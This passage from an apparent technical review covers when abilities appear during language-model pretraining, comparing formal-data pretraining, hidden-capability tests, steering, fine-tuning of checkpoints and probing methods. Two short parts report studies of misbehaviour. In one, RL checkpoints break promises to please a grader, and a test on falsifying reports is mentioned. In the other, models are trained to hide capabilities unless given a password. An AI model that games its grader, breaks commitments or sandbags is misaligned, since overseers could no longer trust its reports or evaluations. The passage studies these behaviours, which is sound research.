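These results make it less likely that the three phases are an artefact of the artificial sentences. They do not show that the same features of the data determine the timing in the larger models, because nobody retrained those models on altered text.

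### Formal data before ordinary text

Researchers can also change when a model sees certain data, for example by training it on sequences with no real-world meaning before it sees ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trained the model on data such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and sequences with duplicates removed, then on the task of interest.

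In one of these tasks, a small transformer received 30 key-value pairs and had to output the value for one key. Its accuracy was about 10% without the first stage and 98% after a first stage of training on nested brackets. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the sequences of their best first-stage data, so it came from the structure of the sequences, not from extra training or the choice of tokens.

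Much of the benefit came from the attention layers. After a first stage of training on removing duplicates, the model reached 19% on the same task if it kept all its weights, but 89% if the researchers kept only the attention layers and reset the rest. This fits the earlier evidence that the search for the right attention pattern causes many plateaus. However, the same first stage lowered accuracy on an addition task from 76% to 45% when the model kept all its weights.

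A model trained first on 2.1 million tokens of formal data also needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model that skipped this step. This saved roughly 300 million tokens out of a total of only about 655 million. More formal data did not always help more.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, extended the idea to about 100 billion tokens of text. Their first stage was 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A program generates each derivation by starting with a conclusion such as "Q or P" and looking for a rule that could produce it. One suitable rule needs the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The program can then derive those premises from others in the same way. It also renames the symbols at random, so the model has to learn the form of the argument. The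 model learns to predict the next line from the premises, the lines so far and the conclusion.

After this stage, Cheng and colleagues replaced the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained all the weights on educational web text. They compared the result with models trained first on brackets, first on simple algorithms such as sorting, or only on text. All the models had 254 million parameters. They tested the models on 17 of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used to compare the order in which models learn skills.

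| First stage | Final accuracy on 17 tasks | Final perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Simple algorithms | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the difference between 11.07 and 11.18 is only about 0.01 nats. The large savings that Jiang and colleagues found in much shorter runs may therefore reflect an early advantage that matters less as training continues. The gain on individual tasks was much larger.

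Cheng and colleagues report that the model trained on derivations reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model trained only on text. But the text-only model finished at 77.3%, so if it reached 80%, it later fell below it. A little noise could therefore change the 36-billion-token difference considerably. The choice of tasks also favours the first-stage models, because the team kept only tasks on which at least one of them reached 80%, which excludes any task that only the text-only model learned.

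The main comparison also uses only one run per condition. The team trained models with additional seeds for 10 billion tokens, but used them to compare internal representations, not when the models learned each task. The seed alone can determine whether a small model learns a task at all, so the seven-point advantage over the model that started with brackets may not appear in repeated runs.

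## Testing for a capability that prompts do not yet reveal

Most of the dates reported so far mark when a model first succeeded on an ordinary prompt, but the model may have had the capability earlier without showing it. To test for this, researchers take checkpoints that fail on the ordinary prompt and try to get the right answer from them another way.

The most direct demonstration comes from image generators. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. How far their results apply to language models is uncertain.

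### Concept space and concept signal

Concept space has one axis for each independent concept, and each point in it is a combination of concept values. For circles that vary in colour and size, it is a plane with colour and size as its axes. Park and colleagues used a classifier to judge the colour and size of the generated circles, so they could plot a model's output as a point on this plane and track how the point moved during training.

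Concept signal measures how much an image changes when only one concept changes. If G is the procedure that turns the concept values z into an image, then:

concept signal of z_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

Suppose red has the RGB values (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue has (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Drawing a circle in the wrong colour gives a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, for each of its pixels. With twice the contrast, the error would be 0.32, so the model would gain more from getting the colour right.

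The models trained on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw small blue circles, which were absent from training. Each prompt was a set of numbers specifying colour and size, not a sentence.

The stronger a concept's signal, the sooner the models learned it. When asked for a small blue circle, they at first produced small red circles if size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour did. Their outputs moved through concept space towards one of the training classes, then turned sharply towards the correct combination. A large imbalance between the two signals delayed the correct result.

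Park and colleagues reproduced these paths with simple equations in which the target moves from the training class to the correct combination. They built this switch into the equations and chose when it happens, so the equations don't explain why the paths turn.

### Getting the right image earlier

The team suspected that, from the turn onward, a model could vary colour and size independently, even though it still drew the wrong circles. They tested this on checkpoints from five runs, using two methods that leave the weights unchanged.

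One method exaggerated the prompt, asking for a blue as extreme as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The other changed the internal conditioning, the vector h into which the network converts the prompt. The researchers strengthened its "blue" component and weakened its "large" component:

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy around step 8,000 in some runs and never did in others. Neither method worked before the turn, and neither did classifier-free guidance, a common technique that amplifies the effect of a prompt.

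Park and colleagues concluded that the later phase of training mainly connects prompts to an ability the model already has. To check this, they put the final checkpoint's module for converting prompts into internal vectors into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, but not all, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same step as the other two methods, so this explanation may hold only for some runs.

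Incomplete training prompts widened the gap between when the model gained the ability and when ordinary prompts revealed it. In a version with shapes, the team hid the word "red" in some of the training prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue triangles, which the model had never seen. As they hid the word more often, the model learned more slowly and its triangles shifted from blue through purple to red, because it had come to associate triangles with red. With the word hidden in half of these training prompts, exaggerated prompts gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

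The researchers also trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, leaving out women with hats. Ordinary prompts for women with hats still failed after two million steps, but changing the internal conditioning began to produce them at around step 500,000. When the researchers left out smiling women instead, the path through concept space made a similar turn, but the model never fully learned the combination. These results suggest that the effect isn't limited to coloured circles, though the photographs are a much less controlled test.

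### Whether the intervention supplies the ability

An intervention that gets the model to produce the right image may have added something the model lacked. The strongest evidence against this is that the same interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, so they were not enough on their own. But an exaggerated prompt could also work by compensating for an ability that is still weak.

Suppose the model draws a small circle in blue once the product of its sensitivity to colour and the difference between the prompt's blue and red values reaches 0.2. That difference is 0.2 for an ordinary prompt and 0.9 for the most extreme one. If sensitivity grows steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 8,000 steps, the extreme prompt starts to work at about step 1,800 and the ordinary one at step 8,000, with no sudden change in the model at either point.

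Testing each prompt strength separately would help distinguish these explanations. If sensitivity grows gradually, the stronger a prompt is, the earlier it should work. If the model changes suddenly, all prompts above a certain strength should start working at about the same step. Park and colleagues tried five strengths at each checkpoint but reported only the best result.

Researchers could learn even more by training a control model only on large blue and small red circles, so that colour and size always changed together. Its training data would include blue circles and small circles but no evidence that colour and size can vary independently. If the same intervention made this model draw small blue circles, the intervention would probably be supplying the combination. Adding random vectors of the same size to the conditioning would show whether any sufficiently large disturbance has this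 effect.

Success with the module from the final checkpoint is harder to interpret. It shows that the earlier network can use the module's output, but the module has been through the rest of training and may have contributed part of the ability.

### Whether the hidden change is sudden

Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking, in which progress measures show a general solution developing gradually before test accuracy jumps. They argue that in their models even the hidden ability appears suddenly, and at nearly the same training step regardless of the random seed.

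The evidence that the capability appears suddenly is weaker than the evidence that ordinary prompts fail to reveal it. The team measured how often an intervention produced the right image, and this score can jump when an underlying quantity grows gradually past a threshold. A fair comparison with grokking would need a continuous measure of how independently the network handles colour and size. The tests also differ, since grokking experiments usually test new examples of a familiar kind, while this one required a new combination of concepts.

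### Steering language models at successive checkpoints

Experiments on language models confirm only part of the image result, that a model can improve during pretraining in ways ordinary prompts do not reveal. The experiments do not show a hidden capability appearing suddenly at the same step in every run, and in one of them prompts worked before the intervention did.

That experiment used steering, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations as it generates text. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, after briefly fine-tuning each one on dialogue. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Before that point, the model could already express anger when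 prompted.

This reverses the order in the image models, but the method may be the reason. She and colleagues extracted a new anger vector at each checkpoint, and the early vectors were mostly noise. They also had ChatGPT rate the anger in each text against an example from the fully trained model, which could favour later checkpoints. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" could steer Apertus-8B from early in pretraining. When steering starts to work therefore seems to depend on the concept, the model or how researchers extract the vector.

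Failure to steer a model is also weak evidence that it lacks a capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the capabilities were there. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning recovered them best without the password, giving examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering was ineffective.

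### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) found a clear case of progress that prompts did not reveal. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With four examples in the prompt, performance stayed flat throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones.

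Pretraining had therefore made some difference that prompting did not reveal. But 6,000 fine-tuning examples may be enough to teach much of the task, and later checkpoints may simply have been easier to teach. Sun and Dredze tested only one small model at successive checkpoints and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares three ways of getting a model to produce text in various writing systems and shows how much the results depend on the method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that modify their effect. A "shift adapter" is a more restricted form of training. The table gives the number of writing systems each method reached at the first checkpoint tested.

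| Method | OLMo-2 1B, after 1 billion tokens | Pythia-12B, after 2.1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 of 42 | 0 of 40 |
| Shift adapter | 0–2 of 42 | 0 of 40 |
| LoRA | 38–39 of 42 | 39–40 of 40 |

In Pythia-12B, the shift adapter needed a checkpoint with about 50 times more pretraining than LoRA did to produce these behaviours. LoRA's success at the first checkpoint doesn't show when the model acquired the capability, since the model may have acquired it earlier or learned it from the LoRA training. Applying LoRA to an untrained model would help distinguish these possibilities.

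Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raises the same problem. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. On a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them.

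The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as an expansion of what the model can do, but the share could also rise if the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt, it will solve 48% of them at least once in 32 attempts. At 18% per attempt, it will solve 99.8%.

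Other results suggest gradual progress. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted the later puzzle scores well, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. These averages could still hide sudden changes in individual skills.

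Comparisons between checkpoints are fair only if each gets the same treatment. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, used brief fine-tuning to track progress from the end of general pretraining to the end of the next stage. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 36% to 74%, but the final checkpoint was fine-tuned for three passes through the data, compared with two for the earlier ones.

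### Telling eliciting from teaching

One way to tell whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it is to measure how much the model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the loss on each of n training examples just before the model learns from it, then subtract what those examples would cost at the final test loss:

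excess description length = Σ loss before learning from each example − n × final test loss

Suppose two models start with a loss of 0.69 nats on true-or-false questions, and fine-tuning brings both down to 0.10. If the first drops to that level after one example, its excess description length is about 0.6 nats. If the second stays at 0.69 for 200 examples before dropping, its excess description length is about 118 nats. The two models have the same loss before and after fine-tuning, but the second had much more to learn.

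*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If the information needed to reach a given level of performance fell sharply between two checkpoints while ordinary prompts still failed, that would be good evidence of a hidden capability in the later checkpoint.

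In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) added the kind of control that the image experiment lacked. They fine-tuned a small random share of the trainable weights and compared the result with models or behaviours for which they expected no hidden tendency.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but the team's ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. Training 5% of the adjustable weights to produce this behaviour had 64% of the effect of training them all. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it had 0% of the effect. Training all the weights erased the difference, and training too few taught the model nothing. Successful fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a hidden capability unless the same amount of training fails on a suitable control.

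The method measures how readily a model adopts a behaviour, not whether it is capable of it. Gemma 3 27B needed at least 25% of the weights to learn to answer English questions in Greek, although it could presumably write Greek already. Kane and colleagues also compared finished models, not successive checkpoints of one training run.

### Patching between checkpoints

The closest parallel to replacing the image model's prompt module is an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, who copied attention patterns from a later Pythia checkpoint into an earlier one. Because the two checkpoints were neighbours, the experiment's success doesn't show how long the earlier model had been ready to use those patterns.

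Pythia models trained with different seeds began to pass at different times, but this does not contradict the image result, because when ordinary prompts began to work also varied there. A direct test would be to patch several earlier checkpoints in each run and see whether the patch starts to work at the same step across seeds.

Patching can also create effects that neither checkpoint has. *Represented but misread* (2026) replaced some of a base model's activations with those of a fine-tuned version. In one case the hybrid scored −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A correct answer from a hybrid therefore does not prove that the earlier model had the capability. Probes avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged, but they may detect a concept before the model can use it.

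### Exposing a tendency to please the grader

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to expose a tendency that ordinary tests miss. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that optimizes only for a high score and one that does what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two using checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models respond to them, so the models could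 not copy the behaviour from the documents.

In the test, a model had to promise not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also measured choices of coding style at four checkpoints, and the tendency to follow the grader generally grew there too. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, affected the later checkpoints' behavior much less, so it is unlikely that these checkpoints had merely become more responsive to the documents in general. The team also found that neither better recall nor longer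 reasoning adequately explained the change.

The experiment is good evidence that training made the model's choice depend more on what it believed the grader would reward, a change that ordinary tests could miss. It does not show when a hidden capability emerged, because the early checkpoint could already break a promise.

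## Tracking a chosen concept with probes

Researchers can train a probe on the model's activations at every checkpoint to see when a concept, such as part of speech, becomes readable from them. Probing leaves the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning and patching.

### From labels to a curve

For part of speech, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on, and set some aside for testing.
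2. Run the sentences through each checkpoint and record the activations at every layer. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. For each layer and checkpoint, train a linear probe to predict a word's label from its activation vector h. Here W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities:

   p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

4. Train a second probe on the same activations, but with a random label for each word in the vocabulary. Subtract its test score from that of the first probe.
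5. Plot the difference against the training step, with one line for each layer.

Each checkpoint needs its own probe because the directions that represent a concept keep changing during training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained probes for nine linguistic tasks on checkpoints of BERT models with five different seeds. They measured the angle between the directions that probes used at successive checkpoints, where 0° means the same directions and 90° means unrelated ones. The angle was about 45° while scores rose fastest, and still 5–20° at the end of training. Between models with different seeds, it was over 80°. A probe trained on one checkpoint could therefore fail on another that represents the concept equally well.

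### What the control probe removes

A probe can succeed even if the model has learned nothing. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a network with random weights still gives each word a recognisable vector. The probe can therefore learn from its own training labels to classify the vector for "the" as a determiner. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probes scored above 60% on part of speech, and on finding which expressions refer to the same thing, before the models' first training step. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) likewise attributes probes' success on models with random weights to word identity.

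Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random labels to measure this effect. In their control task, "cat" might always count as a preposition and "run" as a number, whatever the sentence. A probe can solve the task only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

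They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. For comparison, they replaced those layers with untrained ones and kept ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
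| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer memorised nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to use linear probes, although they miss anything the model represents nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

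Selectivity can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than that of the untrained layers, but 10.5 of those points come from a lower score on the random labels (the control score). Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must rely on something else there. That is reasonable for a finished model, but on a plot of selectivity across checkpoints, a fall in the control score would look as if the model were learning the concept. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control score dropped substantially on a random model, which confirms that it depends on the model as well as the probe. Researchers should therefore plot both scores. In the Pythia models that Wang and colleagues probed for 12 concepts, the control scores hardly changed during training, so selectivity mostly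 followed the score on the real labels.

The level of selectivity is harder to interpret than its rise, because random labels depend only on the word, whereas many real labels depend on the sentence. Wang and colleagues probed for each word's distance from the word it grammatically depends on and for its depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Selectivity for both was negative at every checkpoint because the random labels were easier for the probes to predict than the real ones, but it rose steadily as the models learned.

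Another way to penalise memorising is to measure how many bits it takes to send someone the labels, if that person already has the activations:

codelength = −Σ log₂ p(label | h) + bits needed to describe the probe

A probe that stores a separate answer for thousands of words needs a long description, which adds to its codelength. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that codelength differs greatly between trained and random models, even though probes reach surprisingly high accuracy on random ones. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the codelength at each checkpoint with that at step 0. For part of speech, the codelength kept falling after the ordinary score levelled off around step 10,000, so the concept was still becoming easier to read from the models.

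### The order in which concepts become readable

Probing across training began with Saphra and Lopez's *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018). They trained a two-layer recurrent model on Wikipedia and found that probe scores barely changed, although the model's predictions improved a great deal. Their probe had a hidden layer, so it may have memorised the words instead of measuring what the model had learned. They also tested the model only after each full pass through 227 million tokens, by which time an early rise in the scores might have been over.

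One study compared a recurrent language model with separate networks trained to predict the part of speech, type of meaning or topic of the next word. It used SVCCA, a method that finds the combinations of units in two networks whose activations correlate most strongly. The language model's recurrent layers resembled the part-of-speech network most. They resembled the topic network least, and that similarity took longest to stabilize, which suggested that the model learned local properties of words before the subject of a whole document.

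Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, covered more kinds of knowledge. They retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that predicts hidden words, and tested about 62 checkpoints. They used linear probes for grammatical labels because probes with a hidden layer scored very high even on an untrained RoBERTa. For most other knowledge, they tested the model's own predictions, for example by hiding the word "shampoo" in a sentence about bathing a dog.

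| Knowledge | When the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Grammatical labels | 97% of the improvement in the first 20% of training |
| Facts and common sense | Usually more than half of training to reach 97% of the best score |
| Reasoning | Mostly not learned |

The order was the same for models trained only on Wikipedia, news or stories. How well models learned facts depended most on the source, and the model trained on stories learned them very slowly.

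Part of this order may come from the tests. To name a missing fact, the model must choose one word from its whole vocabulary, while a grammatical probe chooses from a short list of labels and has its own training data. Liu and colleagues also counted each kind of knowledge as learned once the model reached a certain share of its own best score, which can make a weak ability seem to be learned early.

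Later studies agree that much of grammar comes early, but they revise the rest of the picture.

Models learn grammar even earlier than the first studies could show. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues started with public checkpoints, the first of which was saved at step 20,000 of 2 million. Scores on many tasks had already stabilised by then, so they repeated the early part of training and saved 29 more checkpoints. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training.

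In the BERT models, the probe score for topic passed 90% of its final value by about step 10,000, together with part of speech, so topic did not come last. The difference from Saphra and Lopez's result may come from the architecture, since BERT can attend to a whole passage at once while a recurrent network has to carry the topic forward word by word. The two studies also defined topic differently. Saphra and Lopez used which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from, while the later team used 20 discussion groups.

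A single label can also cover both things a model learns early and things it learns late. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that scores for pronouns and determiners stopped improving early, while those for nouns, people and organisations kept rising. Pronouns and determiners are short, closed lists, but new names keep appearing in the training data. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports a similar split in RoBERTa, where scores on grammatical tasks peaked early and name recognition kept improving. Part of what looks like a later stage of learning meaning may therefore be the slow accumulation of vocabulary and facts.

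The failure at reasoning was probably specific to small models of that period. RoBERTa did no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. But Chan and colleagues found that the two largest OLMo-2 models learned to compare countries by area after training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

Sharp stages have less support. In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024), Weber, Bruni and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on one grammatical pattern at a time and measured the effect on 66 others. They isolated each pattern by using the difference between the gradients for a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart. Related patterns came to share more parameters during training, but fine-tuning on a given pattern improved mostly the same other patterns across checkpoints. The models were small and trained on Wikipedia, and the test measures how they generalise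 rather than when they first acquire an ability.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, argue that models learn word forms before meaning. Pythia models began to prefer phrases such as "I love books" to "I love book" by about 100 million training tokens, and this preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Their word embeddings started to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion. The first result is useful evidence about grammar, but the embedding result is weak evidence about meaning because embeddings can keep rotating while the information in them stays readable, as the moving directions in BERT illustrate.

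### Concept Energy

A flat probe curve does not show whether training is still changing how the model uses a concept. Wang and colleagues developed Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the prediction loss at each checkpoint depends on the directions that represent the concept.

The method starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer. At each position in a text, this gradient is a vector g that shows how the loss would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. Averaging these vectors would lose information, because opposite effects cancel. Suppose activations have only two components and the gradients at two positions are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which hides the first component's effect on the loss at both positions.

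The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, avoids this. The outer product ggᵀ is a table of every component of g multiplied by every other, and the AGOP averages these tables over N positions:

G = (1/N) Σ ggᵀ

In the example, both tables have 9 and 1 on the diagonal, while the off-diagonal entries are 3 in one table and −3 in the other. Averaging the tables leaves 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The first component therefore accounts for 9/10 of the total squared gradient.

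The next step is to find the share that belongs to a concept. A linear probe for a concept with C labels uses C − 1 independent directions, so a probe for 16 parts of speech defines a 15-dimensional subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, its share of the squared gradient is

π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a table. A larger subspace captures more of the gradient by chance. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures a share of k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues divide by that share and take the logarithm:

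Optimization Engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a random 16-dimensional subspace would capture 16/1,024, or 1.56%. If the concept's subspace captures 6.25%, four times as much, its Optimization Engagement is 2.

This could still reflect the identity of words rather than the concept. The last step therefore subtracts the result for a probe trained on random labels:

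Concept Energy = Optimization Engagement (real labels) − Optimization Engagement (random labels)

If the control subspace captured 3.125% in the example, its Optimization Engagement would be 1, leaving a Concept Energy of 1.

### Twelve concepts in two Pythia models

Five of the 12 concepts are statistics of word sequences, such as how frequent a token is or how likely it is after the previous one. Four are syntactic: part of speech, the type of a grammatical relation, the length of that relation, and a word's depth in the sentence. The other three are the type of a named entity, the type of a noun and the type of a verb, where a type is a category such as "person" or "motion".

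Wang and colleagues tested every layer of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, most about twice as far into training as the one before. In the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero for most concepts. From step 64 on, it was positive in 87% of measurements for Pythia-410M and 90% for Pythia-1B.

They then compared the interval in which selectivity rose most steeply per doubling of the training step with the time of the first clear peak in Concept Energy. They averaged each time over the layers and treated the two as simultaneous if the averages were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

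In Pythia-410M, the energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts, and the two dates coincided for part of speech. In Pythia-1B, the peak came first for nine concepts. The dates coincided for grammatical relation and depth, and the peak came slightly later for part of speech.

About 45% of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak. Part of speech had a single peak in every layer of both models, while the probability of a token given the previous one had several in at least three quarters of the layers. The loss can therefore become sensitive to a concept again after probes have stopped improving. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement. Training might also reuse the same directions for something new, which a probe would not detect.

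### How much the order proves

The result depends heavily on how the researchers date the energy. They report two alternatives: the peak of the curve, and the point where half of its positive energy has accumulated. The table counts the concepts whose energy came before, at the same time as, or after the steepest rise in selectivity.

| Date used for energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / together / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / together / later |
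|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Choosing the first peak makes an early date more likely. Suppose a curve has n peaks at random times and the steepest rise in selectivity also comes at a random time. The chance that at least one peak precedes the rise is n/(n + 1), or 50% for one peak, 67% for two and 75% for three. This effect cannot explain why the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts, but it weakens the comparison. The 12 concepts are also not independent tests, since they share the same gradients, and each model comes from a single training run.

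The checkpoints are also widely spaced. For eight concepts in Pythia-410M, the energy peak came before the rise in selectivity by more than one checkpoint interval. The lead was shorter for grammatical relations, named entities and noun types. If selectivity rises most between steps 256 and 512, the method dates the rise to step 362, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. An energy peak at step 256 then counts as earlier, although the order of events within the interval is unknown.

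Most of the concepts with the longest leads have curves that are hard to interpret. Two of the eight are the length and depth of grammatical relations, where selectivity was negative and Wang and colleagues advise caution. Five are the word-sequence statistics, whose probes use only one direction, which makes chance fluctuations in Optimization Engagement almost four times as large as for part of speech. In the cleanest curves, those for part of speech and grammatical relations, the two dates are close together.

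Another difficulty is that energy and selectivity both depend on the same probe. Early in training, when a probe can barely read a concept, its directions are a poor guide to where the concept will later be. Wang and colleagues checked for circularity by training separate probes on two halves of the data, using one to measure energy and the other to measure selectivity. The dates hardly changed. But they ran this check only on part of speech in Pythia-410M, where energy had no lead over selectivity. The check would be more informative for a concept where energy has a long lead.

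Even if the loss reliably became sensitive to a concept before probes for it improved fastest, this would not show that the gradients built the concept. A large squared gradient means the loss is sensitive to a direction, but the effects at different positions can cancel when training combines them into one weight update. The researchers state that Concept Energy does not measure whether the model relies on a concept. The results only make it plausible that, for many concepts, this sensitivity appears before the fastest probe improvement.

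### Readable before use

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encoded linguistic properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data. A model therefore may not use a concept that a probe can detect in it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that syntax probes did not explain how well models did on targeted grammar tests.

Wang and colleagues compared selectivity and energy over training for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Their probe used the sentence up to the verb to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Selectivity rose fastest at about step 300 and energy peaked at about step 360, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy at choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose fastest later, at about step 1,400.

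The gap suggests that the probe could read the verb's number before the model made good use of it. However, a rule based only on the last word before the verb would be right 85% of the time on the probe's test. The probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, so its early rise may partly reflect simpler information about that word. The model was also tested on different sentences from the probe.

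Testing use directly requires an intervention on the activations. One method removes the component of an activation h along a direction u of length 1:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

If u carries grammatical number and the model relies on it, removing u should make agreement worse. Removing random directions as a control shows how much damage any removal would do. The method is not always dependable. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* notes that in experiments from 2021, erasing what a probe had found could change behaviour predictably, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

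A more specific test is to patch in the component's value from another sentence. Let h_A come from "The key" and h_B from "The keys":

h′_A = h_A + (u·h_B − u·h_A)u

If the value along u is −2 in the first sentence and 3 in the second, replacing the first value with the second adds 5u. If the model then switches from "is" to "are", and the same replacement along a random direction has no effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the information along u to choose the verb.

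Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied this approach to training in *CausalGym* (2024). According to Wang and colleagues, they searched different layers and positions for directions that changed the model's predictions when swapped, and used the size of the effect to study how mechanisms for particular syntactic structures emerge in stages. This method dates each mechanism by its effect on the model's output, which a probe cannot measure.

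Because the researchers train the direction, they need a control here too. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses random labels, and first checks that each model assigns the right word a higher probability in the right context than in the wrong one. This check is especially important at early checkpoints. If a model gives "is" and "are" the same probabilities after "The key" as after "The keys", there is no difference in its predictions for an exchange of activations to transfer. A probe might succeed at such a checkpoint while the intervention fails, and the delay before the intervention also works would measure how long the model held the information before using it.

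## Finding and tracking features with sparse dictionaries

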